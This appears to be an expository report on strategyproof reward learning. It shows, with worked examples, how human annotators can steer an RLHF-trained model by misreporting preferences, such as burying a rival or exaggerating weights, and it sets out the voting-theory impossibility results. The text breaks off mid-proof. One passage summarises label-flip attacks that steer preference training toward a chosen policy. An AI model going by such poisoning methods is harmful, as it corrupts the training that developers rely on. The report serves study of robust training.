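# Limits on strategyproof reward learning from human comparisons

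## Comparisons, rewards and the incentive to misreport

Reward learning from human comparisons is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A developer shows people pairs of outputs, asks which they prefer, fits a scoring function to the answers, and trains the model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most work on it assumes that people answer honestly. But someone who knows that the answers will shape the model, and who disagrees with the other participants about how it should behave, may get a model closer to what they want by lying. Economists call a method strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Researchers on strategyproof reward learning study which methods have that property and how much must be given up to get it.

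Developers still train on such judgments. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts and to rate and critique sets of possible replies. Developers often break rankings of several replies down into pairs, so the pairwise case covers much of practice. The people who make the comparisons are variously called labelers, raters or voters; this report uses "annotator" for all of them.

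### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline, which starts from a language model trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single right answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so an annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one.

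People are not perfectly consistent, and the fitting step needs some model of how their answers vary. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), a plain number, and makes the chance of preferring y to y′ a logistic function of the difference:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the two rewards are equal, the annotator picks each response with probability 0.5. If the reward for y is one unit higher, the annotator picks y with probability about 0.73, and if it is two units higher, 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of anyone's reward.

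The developer then chooses the reward function r that makes the recorded answers most probable, by maximizing the sum of the log Bradley–Terry probabilities of those answers. The fitted function is the reward model. In practice it is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score.

What remains is to train the policy, the rule π by which the model chooses its outputs. Training pushes up

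(average reward of the policy's outputs) − τ × (distance of the policy from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets how much it counts. Without the second term the policy would drift towards odd outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out a side effect that matters here: when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward between two responses can move a lot of probability from one to the other. An annotator who wants to change the model's behaviour may therefore need to shift the fitted reward only slightly.

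### Rewards as weighted features

To prove anything about this process one needs a more definite form for the rewards. The usual assumption is that they are linear. A feature map φ describes each response by d numbers, its features, and an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them:

rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · φ(x, y),

where θᵢ is the weight vector of annotator i. All annotators share the features and each has their own weights.

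Suppose each response is scored from 0 to 1 on two features, caution and brevity. A user asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. Response A is careful and long, and scores (0.9, 0.2). Response B is blunt and short, and scores (0.3, 0.8). Ana cares mostly about caution and Ben mostly about brevity.

| Annotator | Weights (caution, brevity) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
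|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 1) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| Ben | (1, 2) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

With linear rewards, the fitting step is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, here (0.6, −0.6). This regression can recover each annotator's weights quite accurately from enough comparisons of varied pairs.

Requiring a linear reward is less restrictive than it looks, at least in theory. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that the reward has to be linear only in the chosen features. If someone likes short answers but dislikes very short ones, their reward is not linear in brevity, but it is linear once the feature map also includes brevity squared. Adding features increases d. In real systems, the features come from inside a language model. There are thousands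 of them (4,096 for LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta), and they do not have tidy names like "caution".

The idea of common features with personal weights also has some practical support. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a reward model that learns the features from many people's comparisons, then fits a new person's weights from a handful of that person's own answers. They aimed to give each user a different reward model. Serving everybody with a single model is harder, and lying becomes attractive in that case.

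### Disagreement, error and sabotage

The standard pipeline pools all the labels and fits one reward. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of one common truth, so if Ana picks A and Ben picks B, one of them has presumably made a mistake.

The evidence suggests that most disagreement between annotators is not random error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Excluding ties and slight preferences, the annotators disagreed on about 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. In hand-coded samples of these disagreements, more than three quarters involved things like the length or complexity of the response, or a prompt that allowed more than one reading. Verbosity played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements in the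 first dataset and 44 percent in the second, so brevity is a realistic example of a feature people disagree about. Reward models fitted in the usual way were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

Pooling does not remove such disagreement. Barreto and colleagues describe a subjective question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49 percent unhappy every time, and a model that mixes the two in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The incentive to misreport arises because no model can satisfy everyone.

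Random errors work differently from deliberate misreports and mainly weaken the signal. If Ana clicks the wrong button on one comparison in ten, her chance of recording A over B falls from 0.77 to about 0.71. Such errors pull every probability towards one half, but they reverse someone's ranking of a pair only if they affect more than half of the answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random and found that the average reward gap learned by a small reward model halved when about 16 percent of the pairs were wrongly labelled. A larger model's gap halved at about 33 percent. Real carelessness is not entirely random, since tiredness or the order of the examples can push answers in a particular direction. But careless annotators are not trying to influence the result, and more data or better checks will usually help.

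Some labellers want the training to fail. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately chose the worst output. Researchers usually model deliberate sabotage as an attack of limited size. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, an adversary sees each honest label and can flip up to a fixed number of them. The defence is to design a learner that does not go too far wrong if few labels are flipped. Some attackers want a particular outcome, which brings them close to the strategic case. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers attacks that steer training towards a chosen policy.

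A strategic annotator lies only when lying gets him a model he prefers, unlike a careless or hostile annotator. Ben, for example, wants the model to work and would like it to be brief. A developer can remove his reason to lie by choosing a training method under which lying doesn't get him a better model, but this wouldn't stop someone intent on damage. Ben's wishes also deserve weight, because his real preference for brevity is the information the developer wants, whereas a saboteur's labels are best discarded. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats the collection of feedback as a mechanism in the economist's sense, a set of rules to which people respond. How many annotators reason like Ben is an empirical question, separate from the theorems.

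Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) found in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that whoever decides which people judge which items can steer the trained model, even when every judgment is truthful. The theorems on strategyproofness take that assignment as given.

### Welfare and strategyproofness

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main formal model. Each of k annotators answers n preassigned comparisons according to a linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model. A method takes all the answers and returns one policy π. The setup has no payments and omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

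Annotators care about the final policy, not about the fitted reward as such. Write Jᵢ(π) for the average of annotator i's true reward over the prompts that the model will face and the outputs that it will give. Because rewards are linear, this is simply

Jᵢ(π) = θᵢ · z(π),

where z(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's outputs. In the example, z records how cautious and how brief the model is on average, and that is all Ana and Ben need to know about it.

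Social welfare is the average over annotators:

W(π) = (1/k) × (J₁(π) + … + Jₖ(π)).

Ana and Ben's average weights are (2, 1.5), so response A has welfare 2.1 and response B has 1.8. A policy that maximises welfare therefore gives A. Compared with B, Ana gains 1.2 and Ben loses 0.6.

Some of the choices in this definition are disputable. It counts every annotator equally and assumes that the annotators represent the people the model should serve. It also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference only from consistency, so a person who always picks the careful answer appears to care more about caution than a person who wavers. But the first person may just be more decisive.

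To misreport in this model, annotator i chooses a false weight vector θ̃ᵢ and answers as someone with those weights would, including the Bradley–Terry noise, rather than falsifying labels one at a time. If Ben pretends that his weights are (−1, 4), his chance of choosing A over B drops from 0.35 to about 0.05. Whether this helps him depends on how the method uses the labels.

Let Dᵢ be the labels that annotator i produces when honest, D̃ᵢ the labels produced from a false vector, and D₋ᵢ everyone else's labels. A method π(·) is **strategyproof** if, for every annotator i, every true vector θᵢ, every false vector θ̃ᵢ and every possible D₋ᵢ,

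E[Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))].

The method is **ε-strategyproof** if the same holds with ε subtracted from the right-hand side, so that no lie gains more than ε on average. The condition covers all possible labels from the others, including dishonest ones, so an annotator can know that honesty is best, or within ε of best, without guessing what anyone else is doing. Since ε is in units of reward, an ε of 0.1 would be a minor temptation for Ana, who has 1.2 at stake between A and B, but a serious one for somebody with 0.2 at stake.

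The expectations run over the noise in annotator i's own labels, so the guarantee holds on average, and a lie may well turn out better than the truth on a particular draw of the labels. The definition also doesn't cover an annotator who looks through a finished set of labels and flips three of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such flips on purpose, to keep manipulation separate from cleaning up noise. Ana honestly chooses B over A about 23 percent of the time, and if she notices one of those choices and changes it to A, it is hard to say whether she is cheating or correcting a slip. The exclusion narrows the result, because a real annotator could lie on a few selected comparisons in a pattern that no single weight vector would produce.

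Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving out the labels. In their version, each person reports a weight vector directly, and a method is strategyproof if reporting the true vector is always best for that person. This is easier to analyse but further from practice, where nobody can write down 4,096 weights and the method has to estimate them from noisy choices.

A method that returns the same policy whatever the labels is strategyproof but useless. Estimating every annotator's rewards and maximising their average finds the best policy if all the annotators are honest, but it can also give them a reason to misreport. The question is whether any method can make honest answers the best choice for every annotator and still serve the group well.

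## How a false answer can pay under common methods

The standard pipeline gives Ben a reason to lie. Suppose he and Ana each compare responses A and B many times, and the developer pools their labels. If both are honest, A wins 56 percent of the comparisons (the average of Ana's 77 percent and Ben's 35), and the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward 0.25 higher than B's. If Ben instead answers as though his weights were (−1, 4), A's share falls to 41 percent, the fit puts B ahead by 0.37, and the model gives B, the short answer Ben wanted.

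Ben prefers B in both cases. He lies by hiding how often he wavers. Ana can do the same, and if each always picks their own favourite, the pooled answers split evenly and the developer no longer learns that Ana has more at stake.

With three or more responses, an annotator can also lie about the order of their preferences. Why this helps the annotator depends on how a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons combines conflicting rankings.

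### The pooled fit as a Borda count

Under the Borda rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. A response's Borda score expresses this count as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

Fix one prompt with m responses. Let p(y, z) be the share of all labels on the pair y, z that favour y, and count a response against itself as a tie, so that p(y, y) = 1/2. Suppose the labels cover every pair equally often and the fit is unrestricted, meaning that each response can receive any reward at all. The fit then minimises

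L(r) = − Σ p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Changing r(y) alone affects only the comparisons that involve y, and the slope of L in that direction is

Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)].

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, which gives

Σ_z p(y, z) = Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is m times the Borda score of y. The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)) is the same function for every response. Because σ is increasing, f is too. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

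The proof doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which matters because labels from people who disagree generally won't. The result is much older than reward learning. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and report that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it independently. Zermelo, Bradley, Terry and Ford all assumed that the comparisons came from the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to reward learning and pointed out that annotators may gain by misreporting, since voting theorists already knew that voters can do so under Borda's rule.

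Real reward models match the theorem only roughly. They share parameters across responses and prompts, and annotators never compare most pairs of responses. If a developer samples some responses more often than others, each response's score also depends on which responses it was compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned rewards followed the Borda score closely in a small synthetic test with alternatives on a line from 0 to 1, but that setting is far simpler than a language model.

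### Burying a rival

Suppose three annotators compare four responses. Two of them rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, so A has 8 points, B has 7, C has 3 and D has none.

The example needs some noise to turn these points into fitted rewards. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, note that when a comparison always goes the same way, the Bradley–Terry loss has no finite minimum, because widening the gap between the two rewards always improves the fit. All three annotators put C above D, so without noise the gap between their rewards would grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², to the loss. The penalty adds λt to f(t), which is still increasing, so the Borda order is unchanged. Here it is simpler to assume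 that every label has a 5 percent chance of being reversed. A response with P points then wins a share 0.05 + 0.1 × P of its comparisons with the other three.

Now the third annotator answers as if their ranking were B, C, D, A. Voting theorists call this burying, which means ranking a strong rival below responses one actually likes less. The table shows the resulting rewards relative to D's, since only differences in reward matter.

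| Response | Honest points | Honest share won | Honest reward | Points after the lie | Share won after the lie | Reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.85 | 4.6 | 6 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| B | 7 | 0.75 | 4.1 | 7 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |

B wins without gaining any points. The third annotator lies only when comparing A with C and A with D, so the answers about A and B are unchanged, and 65 percent of the labels on that pair still favour A. An and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the majority's choice when fitted to one pair in isolation, but the sum of such losses over many pairs behaves like a Borda count, which can overrule that majority.

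The penalty for moving away from the starting model does not reduce the lie's effect much. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the ideal policy under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r(y)/τ). If τ = 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, the model trained on honest labels is more than 150 times as likely to give A as B. After the lie, it is about 40 times as likely to give B as A.

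Burying gets more powerful as the list of responses grows. Suppose there are m responses and everyone places A and B in the top two positions. A's lead over B in points is then the number of people who prefer A minus the number who prefer B, regardless of m. A single annotator who drops A from second place to last takes m − 2 points from it. With 20 responses, one such annotator can overturn a majority for A with a margin of up to 17 people. Halpern and colleagues observe that sets of responses sampled from a language model often contain many rewordings of the same answer, and each rewording adds one point to the amount an annotator can take from A by burying it.

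The tactic carries some risk, though. The liar needs to know that A is the main threat to B, and has to hope that A's supporters are honest. Suppose two annotators favour A and two favour B, and all four consider C third best and D worst. If they all move their favourite's rival to last place, A and B get 6 points each, D gets 4 and C gets 8. The model then learns to give C, which all four consider only third best.

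Whether a lie works also depends on how labels are processed before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments keep only the majority's label for each pair. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the three-annotator example, A still beats each of the others by two votes to one, so burying it achieves nothing. Copeland's rule is still open to other lies, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the next section implies. The whole argument assumes a model that picks the highest-scoring response from the full set. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a setting, covered later, in which annotators gain nothing by lying when their labels are pooled and free of noise.

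### Methods that estimate each person's reward

A developer may have reasons to abandon the pooled fit even if everyone is honest, because the Borda winner can have much lower social welfare than another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, X, Y and Z. Sixty percent of annotators value X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values Z at 2. The average reward is 6 for X and 2.8 for Y. But Y beats Z in 90 percent of comparisons and X beats Z in only 60 percent, which gives Y the higher Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57.

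One alternative is to fit a separate reward to each annotator's labels and then choose the policy with the highest average reward. This method takes strength of preference into account, so people can gain by overstating theirs. If Ana and Ben are honest, their average weights favour A, as the previous section showed. If Ben reports (−1, 4) instead of his true weights, (1, 2), the average becomes (1, 2.5), under which A scores 1.4 and B scores 2.3. The developer then picks B, and Ana loses more than Ben gains. A much smaller exaggeration, such as (1, 3.1), would also lead the developer to pick B.

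Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same point about a published method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of average reward. They assume unlimited labels, which removes estimation error, so the method maximises the average of the reported rewards. One annotator has true weights (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). A balanced response has features (1/2, 1/2), and a lopsided one has features (3/4, 0).

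With honest reports, the balanced response has an average reward of 1/2 and the lopsided one 3/8, so the method chooses the balanced response and the first annotator receives 1/2. Suppose the first annotator instead reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike the second feature as strongly as the second annotator likes it. The two opinions on that feature cancel, leaving total weights of (1, 0), and the lopsided response wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first annotator's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second annotator's falls from 1/2 to zero. The first annotator does not care about the second feature, so they lose nothing when the chosen response lacks it.

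Some developers would rather protect whoever fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF, the other method that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine, picks the policy whose lowest reward across annotators is highest. The researchers keep the same two responses and the first annotator's weights of (1, 0), give the second annotator weights of (1/2, 1/2), and omit the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

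| First annotator reports | Response | Reported reward, first annotator | Reward, second annotator | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | balanced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0), the truth | lopsided | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| (1, −1), a lie | balanced | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1, −1), a lie | lopsided | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The lie changes the result from the balanced response to the lopsided one, so the first annotator again moves from 1/2 to 3/4. It works because the annotator claims to get nothing from the balanced response, and so becomes the person the method has to protect.

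The table assumes that the policy must settle on one of the two responses. A policy that can mix them would respond to the same lie by giving the lopsided response 4/7 of the time, which equalises the two reported rewards. The liar's true reward is then 9/14, or about 0.64, which is still better than honesty. A milder lie, reporting (1/2, −1/2), makes the liar look badly off even under the lopsided response, so the method gives that response every time and the liar's true reward returns to 3/4.

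### How much harm one liar can do

In these examples, the liar's gain and the group's loss are both moderate. Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that a single strategic annotator can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". Their proof again uses Pessimistic Social Welfare with unlimited labels. Let B now be the maximum length of a weight vector, L the maximum length of a feature vector, and ε a small positive number. There are k annotators, three features and two responses, one useful and one odd.

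| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful response | √(L² − 2ε²) | 0 | 0 |
| Odd response | 0 | ε | √(L² − ε²) |
| True weights of annotator 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True weights of each other annotator | B/(k − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| False weights of annotator 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

No annotator cares about feature 3, which could be a formatting quirk that appears in the odd response. When everyone is honest, the useful response has a total reward of almost BL and the odd one has a total of ε. The method therefore chooses the useful response, and annotator 1 gets no reward.

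Annotator 1 then claims to care only about feature 3, with the greatest strength allowed. The reported weights now add up to (B, 0, B). The useful response scores B√(L² − 2ε²), and the odd response wins with a very slightly higher score of B√(L² − ε²). The group's true total reward drops from nearly BL to ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the share of the achievable welfare that the group keeps. The lie would also work, by a wider margin, if the useful response had half as much of feature 1.

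The paper defines welfare as the average of the annotators' rewards, but its proof adds them up to get a loss of at least BL − 3ε. Averaged over the k annotators, the loss is about BL/k, which shrinks as the group grows. The claim still holds for the ratio of achieved to achievable welfare, because that ratio goes to zero.

A larger weakness is how little the other annotators care. With L = 1, B = 10, ε = 0.01 and k = 101, each of the hundred honest annotators has a weight of 0.1 on feature 1 and, under the Bradley–Terry model, picks the useful response over the odd one just 52.5 percent of the time. The liar imitates someone who would pick the useful response only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The liar's answers therefore count for as much as those of all hundred nearly indifferent annotators combined.

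If each of the others instead has strength B, the useful response has a reported total of about (k − 1)BL and the odd one about BL, so the lie fails whenever there are at least three annotators and ε is small. More generally, if each of the others has weight s on the useful feature, the lie works only while (k − 1)s is no more than about B, so one liar can outvote roughly B/s honest people. The damage is so large because a method will let people claim much stronger preferences than they typically have.

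The liar's reward rises only slightly here, from 0 to ε. Something like this must happen in any example where total welfare approaches zero and the others' rewards don't fall below zero, because the liar's own reward is part of the total and so must end up near zero too. An annotator who finds lying even slightly unpleasant would not bother. The liar's gain is therefore a poor guide to the group's loss, and ε-strategyproofness, which caps the gain, does not by itself cap the loss, even when ε is small.

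Rescaling every annotator's estimated weights to the same length before averaging would stop one person from outvoting a hundred by claiming stronger preferences, but it would also ignore real differences in how much people care. Annotators could still gain by lying. In the first two-annotator example, both true weight vectors already have length 1. The false report (1, −1) becomes about (0.71, −0.71) after rescaling, the lopsided response still wins by a total of 0.53 to 0.50, and the liar still gets 3/4.

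## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its premises

Every method in the previous section gave someone a reason to lie, and the obvious repairs either failed or allowed a different lie. Voting theorists had seen the same pattern in elections and conjectured that no voting system escapes it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved the conjecture for every deterministic rule. A language model samples its answers, so analyzing reward learning also requires later versions of the theorem, which allow for chance.

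### The theorem

A deterministic voting rule takes a ranking of the alternatives from each voter and returns one winner. An outcome is attainable if some combination of rankings makes it win. A dictatorship is a rule that always picks the favourite of one fixed person from among the attainable outcomes. The theorem is:

*If a deterministic rule has at least three attainable outcomes, accepts every possible ranking from every voter and is strategyproof, then it is a dictatorship.*

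A dictator, in the theorem's sense, is a voter whose top choice wins whatever the others submit, so casting the deciding vote in one election does not make someone a dictator. With only two outcomes, ordinary majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator.

A rule is not strategyproof if even one voter can gain by lying under even one combination of rankings. The theorem therefore does not show how often annotators would find such an opportunity or how much they would gain from it.

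### A proof for two voters, then for more

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only voters, the rule is strategyproof, and the set R of attainable outcomes has at least three members. Ben's menu, M(P), is the set of outcomes his ballot can still produce after Ana submits a ranking P.

1. Ben always gets his favourite item on the menu. If he got anything else, he could gain by submitting whatever ranking leads to the better item.

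2. Ana's favourite outcome in R, call it x, is always on the menu. Since x is attainable, some pair of ballots (Q, Q′) produces it. When Ben submits Q′, Ana can get x by submitting Q, so her honest ballot P must get her x as well, or she would lie.

3. The menu depends only on Ana's favourite. Suppose P and P′ both put x first, but z is in M(P) and not in M(P′). Let Ben rank z first and x second. He then gets z if Ana submits P and x if she submits P′. If P is Ana's true ranking, she gains by submitting P′, which contradicts strategyproofness. So the menu can be written M(x).

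4. M(x) contains either x alone or everything in R. Suppose it contains x and y but not z. Let Ben rank z first and y second, so that he gets y, and let Ana rank x first, z second and y third. If she falsely puts z first, then z is on the menu by step 2 and Ben takes it. Ana prefers z to y, so she gains.

5. Whichever of these two cases holds for one outcome holds for all of them. Suppose M(x) contains only x, but M(y) is all of R. Let Ben rank a third outcome z first, and let Ana rank y first, x second and z third. If she is honest, Ben gets z. If she puts x first, the outcome is x, so she gains.

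Either every menu contains only Ana's favourite, which makes Ana the dictator, or every menu contains everything, which makes Ben the dictator.

Steps 4 and 5 need a third outcome. With just x and y, the rule "choose x if Ana or Ben wants it" gives M(x) = {x} and M(y) = {x, y}, and nobody gains by lying. The proof must also be able to give Ana and Ben whatever ranking each step requires, so it can fail if some rankings are impossible.

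The next case adds a third voter, Carol. An attainable outcome x must win whenever everyone puts it first. Because x is attainable, some set of ballots produces it. If we replace those ballots one at a time with ballots that put x first, x must still win after each replacement, since otherwise the voter whose ballot changed would do better by submitting the old one.

The next step is to have Ana and Ben share a ballot. The resulting two-voter rule is still strategyproof, because a joint lie is one individual lie followed by another, and neither helps. This two-voter rule therefore has a dictator.

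Suppose Carol is the dictator whenever Ana and Ben cast identical ballots. Then she is also the dictator when they vote separately. To see why, suppose separate ballots from Ana and Ben could produce an outcome w other than Carol's first choice. Replacing those two ballots, one at a time, with the same ranking that puts w first would leave w winning. But the two ballots would then be identical, so Carol's first choice should win, which is a contradiction.

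Suppose instead that the shared ballot is the dictator. For each ballot Carol might submit, Ana and Ben face a two-voter rule with all of R attainable, so one of them is its dictator. Carol's ballot cannot affect which one, because if it did, she would sometimes lie to make the dictator the person whose favourite she preferred. The same argument extends the theorem from three voters to four, and so on.

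Gibbard's theorem covers any procedure in which people choose actions that together determine an outcome, not just ranked ballots. The actions could be labels, star ratings or written critiques. Suppose that for each preference a person might hold, they have an action that is best whatever the others do. Then we can build a voting rule that takes people's preferences as input and carries out those actions for them. The argument above applies to that rule, so redesigning the questionnaire does not get around the theorem.

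### Arrow's theorem is about consistency

People often confuse the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from around 1950, which also concludes that only a dictatorship satisfies its conditions. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, distinguishes them by what the rule returns. Arrow studied rules that rank all the alternatives for the group, whereas Gibbard and Satterthwaite studied rules that only pick a winner.

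Arrow's theorem assumes that people report their rankings truthfully. It concerns three conditions on a rule that combines those rankings into a group ranking: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B; the group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B; and no one is a dictator. With three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all three for every combination of rankings.

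The burying example shows that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is closely related to Arrow's theorem. The third annotator reversed the fitted order of A and B by lying only about other comparisons. This was possible because a Borda count violates Arrow's second condition.

Asking people how strongly they feel is a way out of Arrow's theorem, but it does not by itself stop them from lying. For example, averaging everyone's reported rewards meets all three of Arrow's conditions, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the averages for A and B depend only on the rewards for A and B. Yet a person could still gain by exaggerating the rewards they report.

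### Rules that use chance

A policy assigns a probability to each response, so the outcome of reward learning is a lottery. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) worked out which rules for turning voters' rankings, submitted without ties, into a lottery are strategyproof. A rule is strategyproof if ranking honestly maximizes a voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's true ranking.

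Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of one-person rules and duples. A one-person rule ignores every ballot but one. It could be a dictatorship, or a rule that selects Ana's first choice 70 percent of the time and her second choice 30 percent. A duple always selects its outcome from one fixed pair of alternatives. Gibbard gave three examples of such mixtures, which he called unattractive: draw one ballot at random and follow its first choice; draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them; or toss a coin to choose between these two methods.

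One rule of this kind comes close to the pooled fit. It draws two responses and one annotator at random, and returns the response that annotator prefers. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie can only replace a response the liar prefers with one they like less. A response's chance of being returned is proportional to its Borda score. In the example with four responses, A, B, C and D had 8, 7, 3 and 0 points out of 18, so their chances would be 44, 39, 17 and 0 percent. If the third annotator falsely ranks A last, the chances become 33, 39, 22 and 6 percent. This moves probability from A, the annotator's second choice, to C and D, which they like less. The pooled fit is manipulable because it gives nearly all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score, not because it uses Borda scores.

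Gibbard's proof shows that under a strategyproof rule, a voter who swaps two adjacent alternatives in their ranking can change the probabilities of only those two, and the one that moves up must not become less likely to win. The standard pipeline violates this condition, because B's probability rose when the third annotator moved A down past C and D.

Fewer strategyproof rules remain if they must also be efficient, meaning that they never give any probability to a response when everyone prefers some other response to it. The Borda lottery violates this condition because it picks C 17 percent of the time although all three annotators prefer A. Duples violate it too, because everyone may prefer a third response to both members of the pair. With three or more alternatives, only random dictatorships remain. A random dictatorship draws one person by fixed probabilities and picks that person's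 favourite. If the rule must also treat all voters equally, everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, calls this rule the uniform random dictatorship.

A developer could train a model to give each response with a probability equal to the share of annotators who like it best, without drawing anyone's name. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a single fixed model has the same average effect as drawing one person and deploying that person's ideal model.

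Random dictatorship is fair in a sense, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives the example of 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same alternative second. A random dictatorship never picks that alternative, even if everyone likes it nearly as much as their own favourite and would rather have it for certain than face the draw. Gibbard showed that any strategyproof rule that always avoids such results, where everyone would prefer something else, must be a dictatorship by one fixed voter.

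The 1977 theorem can fail when voters report ties, and it covers only ranked ballots. Both limits matter for reward learning. With ties allowed, a serial dictatorship might give Ana her favourite and, if she has several, let Ben choose among them. This rule is strategyproof but is not a mixture of one-person rules and duples. It is still a dictatorship whenever nobody is indifferent, so allowing ties does little to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the theorem beyond ranked ballots to any procedure with finitely many people, alternatives and actions. If each person, whatever their utilities, has an action that is best no matter what the others do, then the procedure is again a mixture of one-person rules and duples when people choose those actions.

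### Reports of intensity

Comparisons contain more information than a ranking, because under the Bradley–Terry model, the consistency of choices between two options indicates the strength of the preference. A method could use this information to find compromises, and a theorem that covers only rankings would not rule that out.

The relevant theorem is about utilities. For a single prompt, annotator i's average reward from a policy is

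Jᵢ(π) = Σ_y π(y) × rᵢ(y),

which is the expected utility of a lottery. The policy is the lottery over responses, and the reward is the utility function. Hylland (1980), in *Strategy proofness of voting procedures*, studied rules that take a utility function from each person and return a lottery. This work, part of a doctoral dissertation, remained unpublished, and Dutta and colleagues later gave a simpler proof. They state the theorem as follows. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each person has a single favourite. If a rule is strategyproof, and gives any favourite that everyone shares with probability 1, then it is a random dictatorship.

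The rule cannot use intensities, even if people report them. The core of the two-person proof shows why. Suppose Ana's favourite is A, Ben's is B, and each likes C almost as much as their own favourite. A sensible rule would give C some probability c, leaving probability a for A and b for B.

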